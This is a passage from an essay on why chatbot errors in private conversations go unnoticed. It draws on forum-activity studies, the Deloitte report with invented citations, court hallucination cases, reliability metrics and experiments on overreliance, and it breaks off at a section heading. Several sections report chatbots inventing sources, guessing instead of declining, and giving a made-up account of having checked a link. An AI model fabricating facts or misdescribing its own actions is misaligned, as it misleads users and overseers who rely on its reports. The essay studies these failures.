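"Unpublished" most plainly means that nobody else sees the answer, so no second reader can catch a mistake that the doctor misses. It can also mean that nobody records the mistake. The doctor may notice it, check a handbook and give the right dose without telling anyone. A third meaning is that nobody can cite the answer. Ingals could refer readers to line 13 of page 353, but readers can't look up a sentence on one doctor's screen.

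These problems don't always occur together. If she shows the answer to a colleague, a second person has read it, but there is still no record. If she warns her department that a chatbot gave her a per-kilogram dose, she has recorded the error, but her colleagues can't look it up. Some chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation, which others can cite, but the link documents only one instance of the error.

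The people with access to an answer also often aren't the ones who could recognize an error in it. The user has the text but often lacks the knowledge to judge it, which may be why she asked. The provider has logs of many conversations but no record of which answers were false. An engineer could search for answers that contain both "hydromorphone" and "per kilogram", if privacy rules allowed it, but would first have to know that the combination is wrong. Outsiders, including a hospital pharmacist who might recognize the overdose at a glance, never see the answer and have no sign that there is something to check.

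A lawsuit can force the disclosure of a conversation. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, so they lack the protection from disclosure that a client's conversations with a lawyer have. But a court is likely to look at a conversation only after someone suspects that it matters.

### Places with a second reader

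On Wikipedia, the person who corrects a mistake is often neither its author nor its first reader. Public question-and-answer sites work similarly. On Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other with code, anyone can read a question and its answers, vote the answers up or down, and comment on a mistake, so the person who asked doesn't need to know enough to spot it. A bad answer may stay up for years, but the objection appears beneath it, where the next person with the same problem sees both.

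If people take their questions to a chatbot instead, they lose those other readers. Activity on Stack Overflow fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An early version of the best-known study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), reported that weekly posts dropped from around 60,000 to 40,000 within six months. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), estimated a 25 percent fall relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected.

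The mix of questions changed too. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort 54,600 randomly chosen Stack Overflow questions by difficulty. Basic questions made up about a third of the total before ChatGPT and 6.7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The advanced share could have risen simply because people posted fewer basic questions. The loss of easier questions came almost entirely from topics that Stack Overflow already covered heavily. This makes the loss less serious for the public record, because the site probably still has good answers to many of those questions.

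The lack of a public record may be more serious for the people asking questions. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier research that found the decline in activity mainly among newer users, while experienced contributors stayed active. If beginners have moved to chatbots, they are now the most likely to read a wrong answer without anyone else seeing it, and they are also the least able to recognize that it is wrong.

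The pattern was different on Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion communities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tracked 26 communities where people ask for practical information on subjects such as law, personal finance and medicine. They compared these with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute. Between December 2022 and May 2023, posts in the informational communities were up an estimated 5.1 percent on a year earlier, relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

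Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when any "effect" had to come from communities diverging for other reasons. Some of these false effects were as large as the declines that other researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Communities for idle curiosity, for instance, had already been shrinking by about 18 percent a year, so the 18.3 percent fall in their posts after the launch is not clear evidence that people were asking a chatbot instead.

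The main Reddit comparison ends six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used chatbots, so it doesn't show what has happened since. It also doesn't overturn the findings on Stack Overflow, where Han and colleagues found no similar change in topics in the years before ChatGPT. Taken together, the studies suggest that chatbots have probably replaced public forums for many easy programming questions, but there is no good evidence that people in general stopped asking each other for help in that early period. Even if chatbots had displaced no public questions, people would still be getting many more answers that nobody else reads.

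### Reading real conversations

Researchers can check chatbot answers that only the user would otherwise see, if users agree to share their conversations. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked a random sample of 50 conversations from PRISM, a collection in which paid participants talked with various language models and chose between their responses. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error.

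Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or a nonexistent book credited to a real author. Some were false statistics that reputable publications also repeat. Two of the errors concerned health, including an underestimate of deaths from pregnancy in the United States. Users did not always notice the errors, and in two cases a user picked the response with the most mistakes.

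Twelve responses are too few to establish an error rate. Even if they were a random sample of all the factual responses in PRISM, nine errors out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from about 43 to 95 percent. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale spent at most 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsubstantiated if they had found no reputable source by then, so a few of the "errors" may be true statements that are hard to trace. The conversations also date from 2023, so the models are old.

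Users' knowledge made a large difference. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing a model until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. A provider that treated every objection as a sign of error would therefore count some correct answers as errors, and would receive no objections from the people who picked the worst response.

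For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Erdal (2025) searched WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, partly by looking for user complaints and runs of apologies from the chatbot. Erdal identified 24 conversations in which a user recognized an error and challenged it over several turns, and analyzed six of them in detail. Because Erdal chose conversations in which users had noticed and challenged errors, they show how people react to errors they notice, but not how often people notice them.

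In one of the six, a user wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop and got one wrong link after another. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologized and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, though it had not checked anything. Erdal argues that such explanations are inevitably misleading, because the model has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer and generates text that fits the complaint. The user gave up and went to look for the page alone. Nobody else would have seen the complaint if the conversation had not become part of a research collection.

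### A government report with invented sources

Errors are much easier to expose once someone puts a chatbot's output in a document that other people read. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited several works that do not exist.

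In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte later explained how the errors got into its report. Near the end of the project, its staff gave AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations, and asked the tools to complete the citations in the required style. The staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

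The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had commissioned the report, also missed the invented sources. Its papers include a list of problems that an official sent to Deloitte three days before the final version. Nine entries are about broken links and three are about page numbers, but none are about invented sources. A broken link is obvious to anyone who clicks on it, whereas a well-formatted reference to a nonexistent book looks like any other reference.

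Once the report was public, one reader with the right background was enough to find its errors. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it attributed to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

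The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released emails containing questions a journalist sent it on August 22, 2025. The journalist listed two nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, along with the pages of the report that cited them, and said Crawford had confirmed that neither existed. Five days later, the journalist pointed out more errors. The report misspelled a judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

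Officials then checked each footnote and marked it "Accurate" or "Review required", sometimes adding "Unable to find". They found, for example, that one reference mixed up its two authors' first names. Some of the mistakes they marked, such as wrong dates, may have been ordinary human errors.

Deloitte sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a corrected report on September 26, and the department published it a week later. The department's web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, but repaid the last installment of its fee, about A$97,600 of A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) formally apologized and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. The department replaced the report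 again on February 3, 2026, to make further corrections.

This is close to how Elsevier corrected its handbook. The report was a fixed text that everyone could read, and critics could identify each mistake by page. But the corrections applied only to Deloitte's report, and the AI tools that had produced the citations were no less likely to cite a nonexistent book for the next person. The prompts and responses also stayed private, since Deloitte runs its main in-house tool in a private cloud to keep them confidential. Outsiders could compare the published footnotes with library catalogs, but they couldn't see what the staff had typed or which references the tools had changed.

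Readers could suspect that AI had caused the errors but could not prove it, and even the client had to wait for an explanation. In September, the department complained that Deloitte had apologized for the errors without telling it that AI was the cause. The department had learned this from Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance.

### Invented citations in court

Courts have produced the largest public record of chatbot errors. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026.

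This kind of error is unusually likely to be caught in a court filing, because the other side has a reason to check it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers who had cited them at first stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and explained why in a public ruling. If they had used the same answers to advise a client in private, the error might never have come out.

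Even this record, which includes the false citation and the judge's response to it, often doesn't identify the AI tool that generated the citation. A provider would need that detail to fix the problem. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the database in October, when it listed 1,492 American cases. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The database named the AI tool in only 117 of the cases involving lawyers, and usually described it as "implied" or "unidentified" in the rest.

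The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The most recent figures may rise as more decisions come to light. Lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully before they file, which would reduce the number of cases even if chatbots invented as many citations as before.

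Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that AI's legal mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opponent has a strong reason to expose a fake case, but much less reason to point out that the other side missed its best argument.

### Why known errors are a biased sample

The public learns of a chatbot error only if someone other than the user sees the output, recognizes the mistake, and reports it. If chatbots make N errors of some kind, a share s of them reaches another reader, and someone recognizes and reports a share r of those, the number of known errors is N × s × r.

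Suppose chatbots invent 10,000 legal citations and give 10,000 wrong drug doses. If 5 percent of the citations end up in court filings or reports, and someone exposes 40 percent of those, the public learns of 200. If only 0.1 percent of the doses reach another reader, and someone reports 20 percent of those, the public learns of two. Invented citations would then seem a hundred times as common as wrong doses, although the chatbots made equal numbers of both. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody knows what shares of these errors actually spread or get reported.

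The filters favor errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a book and fail to find it, but it takes a specialist to show that a real book doesn't support the claim attached to it. The filters also favor errors in professional documents over those in private decisions, and errors in countries with open records. Charlotin says his coverage is particularly strong for the United States because court information is more accessible there. Medical errors tend to become known only when they cause serious harm, as with the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and only if a doctor asks about chatbots and writes up the case.

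The bias can also make chatbots look worse than they are, because correct answers are just as private as wrong ones and nobody keeps a database of accurate citations. A person who knows chatbots mainly from news stories about fake cases may overestimate how often they are wrong. The count of 2,334 cases has no denominator, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated material that was correct or that no one challenged. The count shows that the problem is real and widespread, but a lawyer can't use it to estimate how likely the next citation is to be fake.

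### The value of privacy

Many people would consider a chatbot's privacy a benefit. Someone may want to ask about a sexually transmitted infection, a debt or a violent partner without telling a forum full of strangers, and some users would get no answer if they couldn't ask privately. Ibrahim and Zaki describe a theory from earlier research that people confide more easily in a machine because it does not judge them. They chose not to follow individual Reddit accounts because some of the communities they studied are for people in crisis or survivors of abuse, and the research could have exposed those members.

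Survey evidence on how much people value this privacy is limited. When PRISM's organizers asked 1,500 people to describe how an AI model should behave, 49 percent asked for truthfulness and only 2 percent for privacy. But they answered in a few sentences, with whatever came to mind, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that people may leave out things they take for granted. The question was also about how a model should behave, not who can read the logs.

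A doctor can look up a dose in a printed handbook without anyone knowing, and another reader can still report a mistake on the same page. A chatbot writes its answer during a private conversation, so if the doctor keeps her question private, other people usually can't see the answer to report a mistake in it.

A user who gets a wrong drug dose from a chatbot could publish the error without publishing the conversation. She could remove her name and the patient's details, then post the question and the wrong dose or send them to an incident database that accepts such reports. Others could then try to reproduce the error, which works well for errors that appear without any personal context. But if the chatbot gave the wrong dose because of a week of notes about children's antibiotics, removing the private details also removes the cause.

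## Seeming reliable and being reliable

Users can report only the errors they notice. Whether the doctor doubts a per-kilogram dose of hydromorphone depends partly on how reliable the chatbot seems to her, which can differ from how reliable it is.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Reliability here means how consistently a chatbot answers correctly across a stated range of questions and users. The range matters because a chatbot that does well on exam questions in English may do worse on questions about drug doses, or with people who write in another language.

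Accuracy on a single test measures only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sets out four dimensions of reliability for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The dimensions are drawn from how engineers assess reliability in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

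- Consistency: whether the system behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness: whether it still works when conditions change, for instance when a user rewords an instruction or a tool fails.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how much harm its failures cause.

They then defined twelve measures. One of these, outcome consistency, scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds. The score is 1 if the system always succeeds, only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0 if it succeeds in half. A system that always fails also scores 1, so consistency means little without accuracy.

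Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when it states 80 percent confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. A model that is right 80 percent of the time and states 80 percent confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers.

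Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose a lot over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on the customer service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

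Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim, and most of the tasks involve more than answering a factual question. Mistakes in the tests can also distort the results. The customer service set originally had 50 tasks, 24 of which contained errors such as wrong answer keys. When the researchers removed those tasks, most models looked better calibrated, because a wrong key can mark a confident, correct answer as wrong and make the model look overconfident.

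Rabanser and colleagues point out that an unreliable assistant can still be useful if a person reviews its work before it takes effect. With a chatbot, the user is usually the only reviewer, and the review helps only if she can recognize a wrong answer.

### The argument from appearances

Apparent reliability is how reliable a chatbot seems to its users, judged from what they can see. Suppose that a share e of its answers are wrong and a user recognizes a share d of those errors. She then sees errors in e × d of the answers. If the chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time and she recognizes one error in five, it seems to be wrong only 2 percent of the time. (Users can also reject correct answers, which makes a chatbot seem less reliable than it is.)

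The argument that chatbots seem more reliable than they are runs as follows.

1. People who can't check an answer directly judge it by its fluency, detail and citations, and by how often the source has been right before.
2. In chatbot answers, these cues are only weakly related to the truth.
3. People therefore accept many wrong answers as right.
4. People don't check or report an answer that they accept.
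5. So a chatbot can seem more reliable than it is, and many of its errors go unnoticed.

### What people go by

Some evidence suggests that people judge answers by their form. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had human evaluators rate the answers of several anonymized chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and plausible citations, and they accepted wrong answers that were well written. They tended to confuse criteria such as correctness and relevance. But the researchers changed the rating forms as well as the tasks from round to round, so they can't tell how much of the shift was due to the denser tasks.

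In a survey of 1,000 American AI users reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), most said they checked answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the chatbot's sources. People may overstate how often they check, but the survey shows that they know answers can be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

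In some experiments people trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgment. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers of varying quality and made less use of it than they could have. The advice in these experiments was a judgment with a level of confidence, and people may respond differently to several paragraphs of fluent explanation.

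### How well the cues track the truth

A cue is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. If 98 percent of a chatbot's right answers are fluent and 98 percent of its wrong answers are too, fluency doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Fluency is some evidence of accuracy in human writing, because a person who doesn't know how doctors dose hydromorphone would find it hard to write a detailed paragraph about it. A language model can produce such a paragraph whether or not the dosing information is correct.

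Citations are more useful, as long as the user opens them. Warren and colleagues review earlier research in which chatbots misrepresented their sources or cited sources that did not exist. In one experiment they review, people who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on an answer, although some still relied on wrong ones. Others often didn't click the links, so for them a citation did little more than make the answer look careful.

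A tool's past accuracy should be a better guide to its reliability than the style of its answers. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people learn from it. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five had errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

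People therefore rely less on a tool after seeing it fail. But between one error in ten and five in ten, the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while the expected reward falls from 45 cents to 25. Participants who saw one error bid far less than 45 cents, so as a group they did not trust the tool too much. Some may have bid low because they had to write their own prompts and doubted their skill.

The average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected the errors on easy diagrams to put people off more. AI systems often fail at tasks that people find easy, which makes their failures hard to anticipate.

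The tool's errors in this experiment were obvious because participants saw both the intended diagram and the result, and then a summary of the tool's performance. A chatbot user has no such summary. If she mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, she counts it as a success and becomes more likely to trust the next answer.

The most useful cue would be the chatbot admitting that it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess instead. It contains 6,000 factual questions in six fields, including law and health. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 30, its rate is 25 percent, because it guessed on 10 of the 40 questions it couldn't answer.

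Models can differ greatly on this measure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reported rates of 26 percent for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 64 percent for Grok 4 and 81 percent for GPT-5, all of which are now old models. When Haiku couldn't answer a question, it usually declined, while GPT-5 usually guessed. A user who has learned from one product to trust direct answers could be badly misled by another.

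The share of questions a model gets wrong depends on how much it knows as well as on its hallucination rate. GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and guessed on 81 percent of the rest, so it gave wrong answers to about 49 percent of all questions (0.81 × 61). Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly but guessed much less often, so it gave wrong answers to about 22 percent. But because Haiku also gave far fewer right answers, both models were wrong on a little more than half of the questions they tried to answer.

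The questions are meant to be difficult, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons between the 2025 rates and later ones are unreliable.

### Confidence labels and source labels

Chatbot makers could display a cue of their own, such as "85 percent confidence", next to each answer. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta at the time, tested such factuality indicators with 5,151 people. Each person saw an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine with one indicator or none. The indicators showed confidence as a label, a percentage or a phrase, or gave information about sources.

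Both kinds of indicator had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The disappearance is less of a problem than the small size of the initial effect, because nobody needs a confidence label for an answer they know to be wrong, and in ordinary use people often never find out. On medical questions, people were skeptical whichever indicator they saw.

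Interviews with eight users suggest that confidence labels are hard to design partly because people interpret them differently. Some took "85 percent" to be the probability that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the conversation. One user said that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

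A confidence indicator can also be no better than the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability is uneven, so some wrong answers would carry a high confidence label. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed could accept a correct answer marked "low confidence", but said a wrong answer marked "high confidence" would seriously damage their trust.

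### How often people follow wrong advice

The best-known evidence that people accept wrong answers comes from Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

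In the first experiment, 121 people attempted seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right, 25 percentage points more, and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong, 14 points less (the paper's summary gives 15).

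Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, to 77.0 percent. Part of that increase was justified, because the group with access solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, some 5 points more than the group without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and both groups were overconfident to begin with.

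When the chatbot was set to be wrong and participants chose to consult it, they accepted its advice 73.2 percent of the time. They rejected the advice and solved the puzzle 19.7 percent of the time, and in the remaining 7.1 percent they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. These figures combine all the experiments, which covered 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle, and include people who had a time limit or received rewards for accuracy. The figure of about 80 percent that also circulates comes from the first experiment alone, where the same rate was 79.8 percent.

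News reports on how often people accept a chatbot's faulty reasoning often leave out that the figure covers only cases in which people consulted the chatbot. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reported that people accepted faulty reasoning "a whopping 73.2 percent of the time". Shaw did state the condition in an interview for PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). The condition matters because, in the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 percent of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong. They followed its wrong advice on 79.8 percent of the puzzles where they consulted it, or about 42 percent of all the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong.

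Even with the right denominator, 80 percent probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same answer without it. The 14-point loss in accuracy is better evidence of harm, because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who did not.

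People who consulted the chatbot followed its right answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not much. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. The improvement depended on immediate feedback, which chatbot users rarely get.

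### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could leave a question blank or write "I don't know", and some could also get an answer from a language model.

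The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong. If it had usually been right, following it would have been sensible, and they could not have distinguished good judgment from overreliance. The experiments therefore don't measure how accurate chatbots are. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 were often right on five of the six questions.

The three most quoted results come from different parts of the research, although The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents them together. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 percent of questions without the model and 3 percent with it. Accuracy fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent across the groups that had no money at stake. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

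People who stop saying "I don't know" aren't necessarily showing poor judgment, because guessing is reasonable when a wrong answer has no penalty. Some participants therefore earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In an experiment that reminded them of these payments at every question, people without the model declined 41 percent of the questions and answered 27 percent correctly. People who could consult it declined 8 percent and answered 16 percent correctly. At those rates, the average person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the model and about 36 cents with it.

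The effect occurred even when people did not choose to ask the model. In the last experiment, its answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries appear above search results. Among people with no money at stake, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35 to 1 percent.

Participants had no warning that this model was unusually bad at these questions, and many may have expected it to be as good as the chatbots they normally use. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. If they do, accuracy would suffer less, but people would still lose a signal that an answer needs checking.

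### Who checks an answer

Real users can check a chatbot's answer in another browser tab. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether that solves the problem. Each of the 199 participants got six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. They could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

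Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked regardless of the question and others never did, so some spent effort checking right answers while others accepted wrong ones that a search might have exposed. Participants were paid the same for right and wrong answers, so they had less reason to check than someone making a real decision.

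The chatbot's style also affected how often participants agreed with its wrong answers. Half of them used a warm, friendly chatbot, and they agreed more often than the half who used a neutral one. This is direct evidence that a cue unrelated to accuracy can affect what people accept.

People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while people who used ordinary web search did not. This benefit may not extend to errors that chatbots make themselves, because the researchers had chosen the wrong answers and a second chatbot had no particular reason to repeat them. As the Scrum questions showed, models from different companies can make the same mistake, and a second chatbot is then more likely to confirm it.

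Even careful checking can give the wrong result if the reference is out of date. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but according to a note by Yazan and colleagues, it later became Guyana.

### When errors become rare

As chatbots become more accurate, their users can become less able to notice the errors that remain. People monitor a system less closely as they come to trust it, which researchers who study automation call complacency. Agarwal and colleagues saw a related effect in their fact-checking experiment, where people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although they gave its predictions too little weight overall.

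In an invented example, a user checks randomly chosen answers from a chatbot, and a check always reveals an error if there is one. When the chatbot's error rate is 20 percent, she finds an average of one error for every five answers she checks. If the rate falls to 1 percent, she has to check an average of 100 answers to find one. Checking may come to seem like a waste of time, and she might go from checking half of the answers to checking 2 percent. She would then catch 2 percent of the errors instead of half, although the number she misses would also fall, from 10 to about 1 per 100 answers.

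| Per 10,000 answers | 20 percent wrong, half checked | 1 percent wrong, 2 percent checked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors found | 1,000 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 1,000 | 98 |
| Missed errors as a share of all answers | 10 percent | about 1 percent |
| Missed errors as a share of all errors | 50 percent | 98 percent |

She is much better off with the second chatbot, because she now acts on a wrong answer about once in a hundred times instead of once in ten. But the number of errors fell by a factor of 20, while the number she found fell by a factor of 500. If she asks ten questions a day, she will find an error about once every 500 days. She could use the chatbot for a year without finding any, and conclude that it doesn't make mistakes.

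A chatbot can become harder to correct as it improves, partly because users check its answers less. Users can report only the errors they find, and they leave many of those unreported. A provider that counted complaints would see them almost disappear and could easily overestimate how much the chatbot had improved.

### Is it rational to trust a mostly correct source?

It can be reasonable to accept most answers without checking them, just as people use a handbook without verifying every figure. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) makes the same point about well-defined tasks in which AI is more accurate than people.

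Checking an answer is worthwhile when the probability of an error, multiplied by the cost of acting on it, is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes 50 cents' worth of someone's time and a missed error would cost $10. The expected loss from not checking is $2 at a 20 percent error rate, which justifies the check, but only 10 cents at a 1 percent error rate, which does not. An error in a dose of hydromorphone could do so much harm that even a very low error rate justifies looking in the handbook.

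This is a good defense of people who don't check low-stakes answers, but it assumes that they know the error rate. A user knows only how reliable the chatbot has seemed to her, which leaves out every error she has missed. The participants in the film experiments would have been right to follow a model that was usually correct, but nothing in the answers they saw showed them that this model wasn't usually correct.

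Average accuracy also doesn't show which answers to check. A chatbot that is right 99 percent of the time overall may be right only 70 percent of the time on children's doses of a rarely used drug, and a doctor who relies on the overall figure for those doses will check too little. She could correct for this if the chatbot expressed more doubt where it was more often wrong, but some models do this poorly.

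The rule also covers only the consequences for the person who decides whether to check. This does little harm with a handbook, because readers benefit from each other's checks. If 100 doctors read the same wrong dose and each has a 2 percent chance of checking it, the chance that at least one will find the error is 87 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If a chatbot gives a wrong dose to one doctor in private, the chance that anyone finds the error is 2 percent.

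The difference between seeming reliable and being reliable is smaller for patterns of errors. If a chatbot gives a million answers, 1 percent are wrong, and users check 2 percent of all the answers, they will find about 200 errors. Those could be enough to reveal a common pattern, but only if someone collected and compared them.

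## What an audit by sampling can establish

An auditor can estimate how common wrong answers are in private conversations, even though nobody can list them all. She asks a chatbot a set of questions, grades the answers against a trusted reference, and uses the share that are wrong to estimate the error rate among answers she hasn't seen. The estimate doesn't depend on users noticing errors. An auditor with a handbook open will mark a per-kilogram dose of hydromorphone as wrong, however fluent the answer is.

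### Choosing what to sample

The claim "This chatbot is wrong 5 percent of the time" is incomplete. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability needs to define failure, describe the conditions in which the system operates, and give evidence from those conditions. They also note that calculating a failure rate requires a record of how much people used the system, as well as a count of failures. Charlotin's database of court cases lacks that usage figure, but an auditor always has it because she decides how many questions to ask.

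Ideally, an auditor would draw questions at random from those that people really ask. Only the provider has those, so outsiders use popular web searches, consult experts, or write the questions themselves. This choice can greatly change the result. Utah, for example, requires voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them if the signature matches. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) asked six models about this rule directly, and 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail in Utah, only nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained what happens if a voter leaves them out. An auditor who asked only the direct question would have overestimated what an ordinary voter learns.

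The auditor also has to decide whose answers to measure. Most auditors start each question in a new conversation with no stored history. This makes the test easier to repeat but misses any error that depends on a user's past conversations. Results can also depend on the language, location and product tested. Many auditors use an API, which lets software send text directly to a model. This is faster than typing into an app, but the app may add hidden instructions and safeguards that the API lacks.

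Whatever she chooses, the result applies to the product as it was during the test. Pan and colleagues write that when a prompt, model or tool changes, someone has to retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

### How many answers it takes

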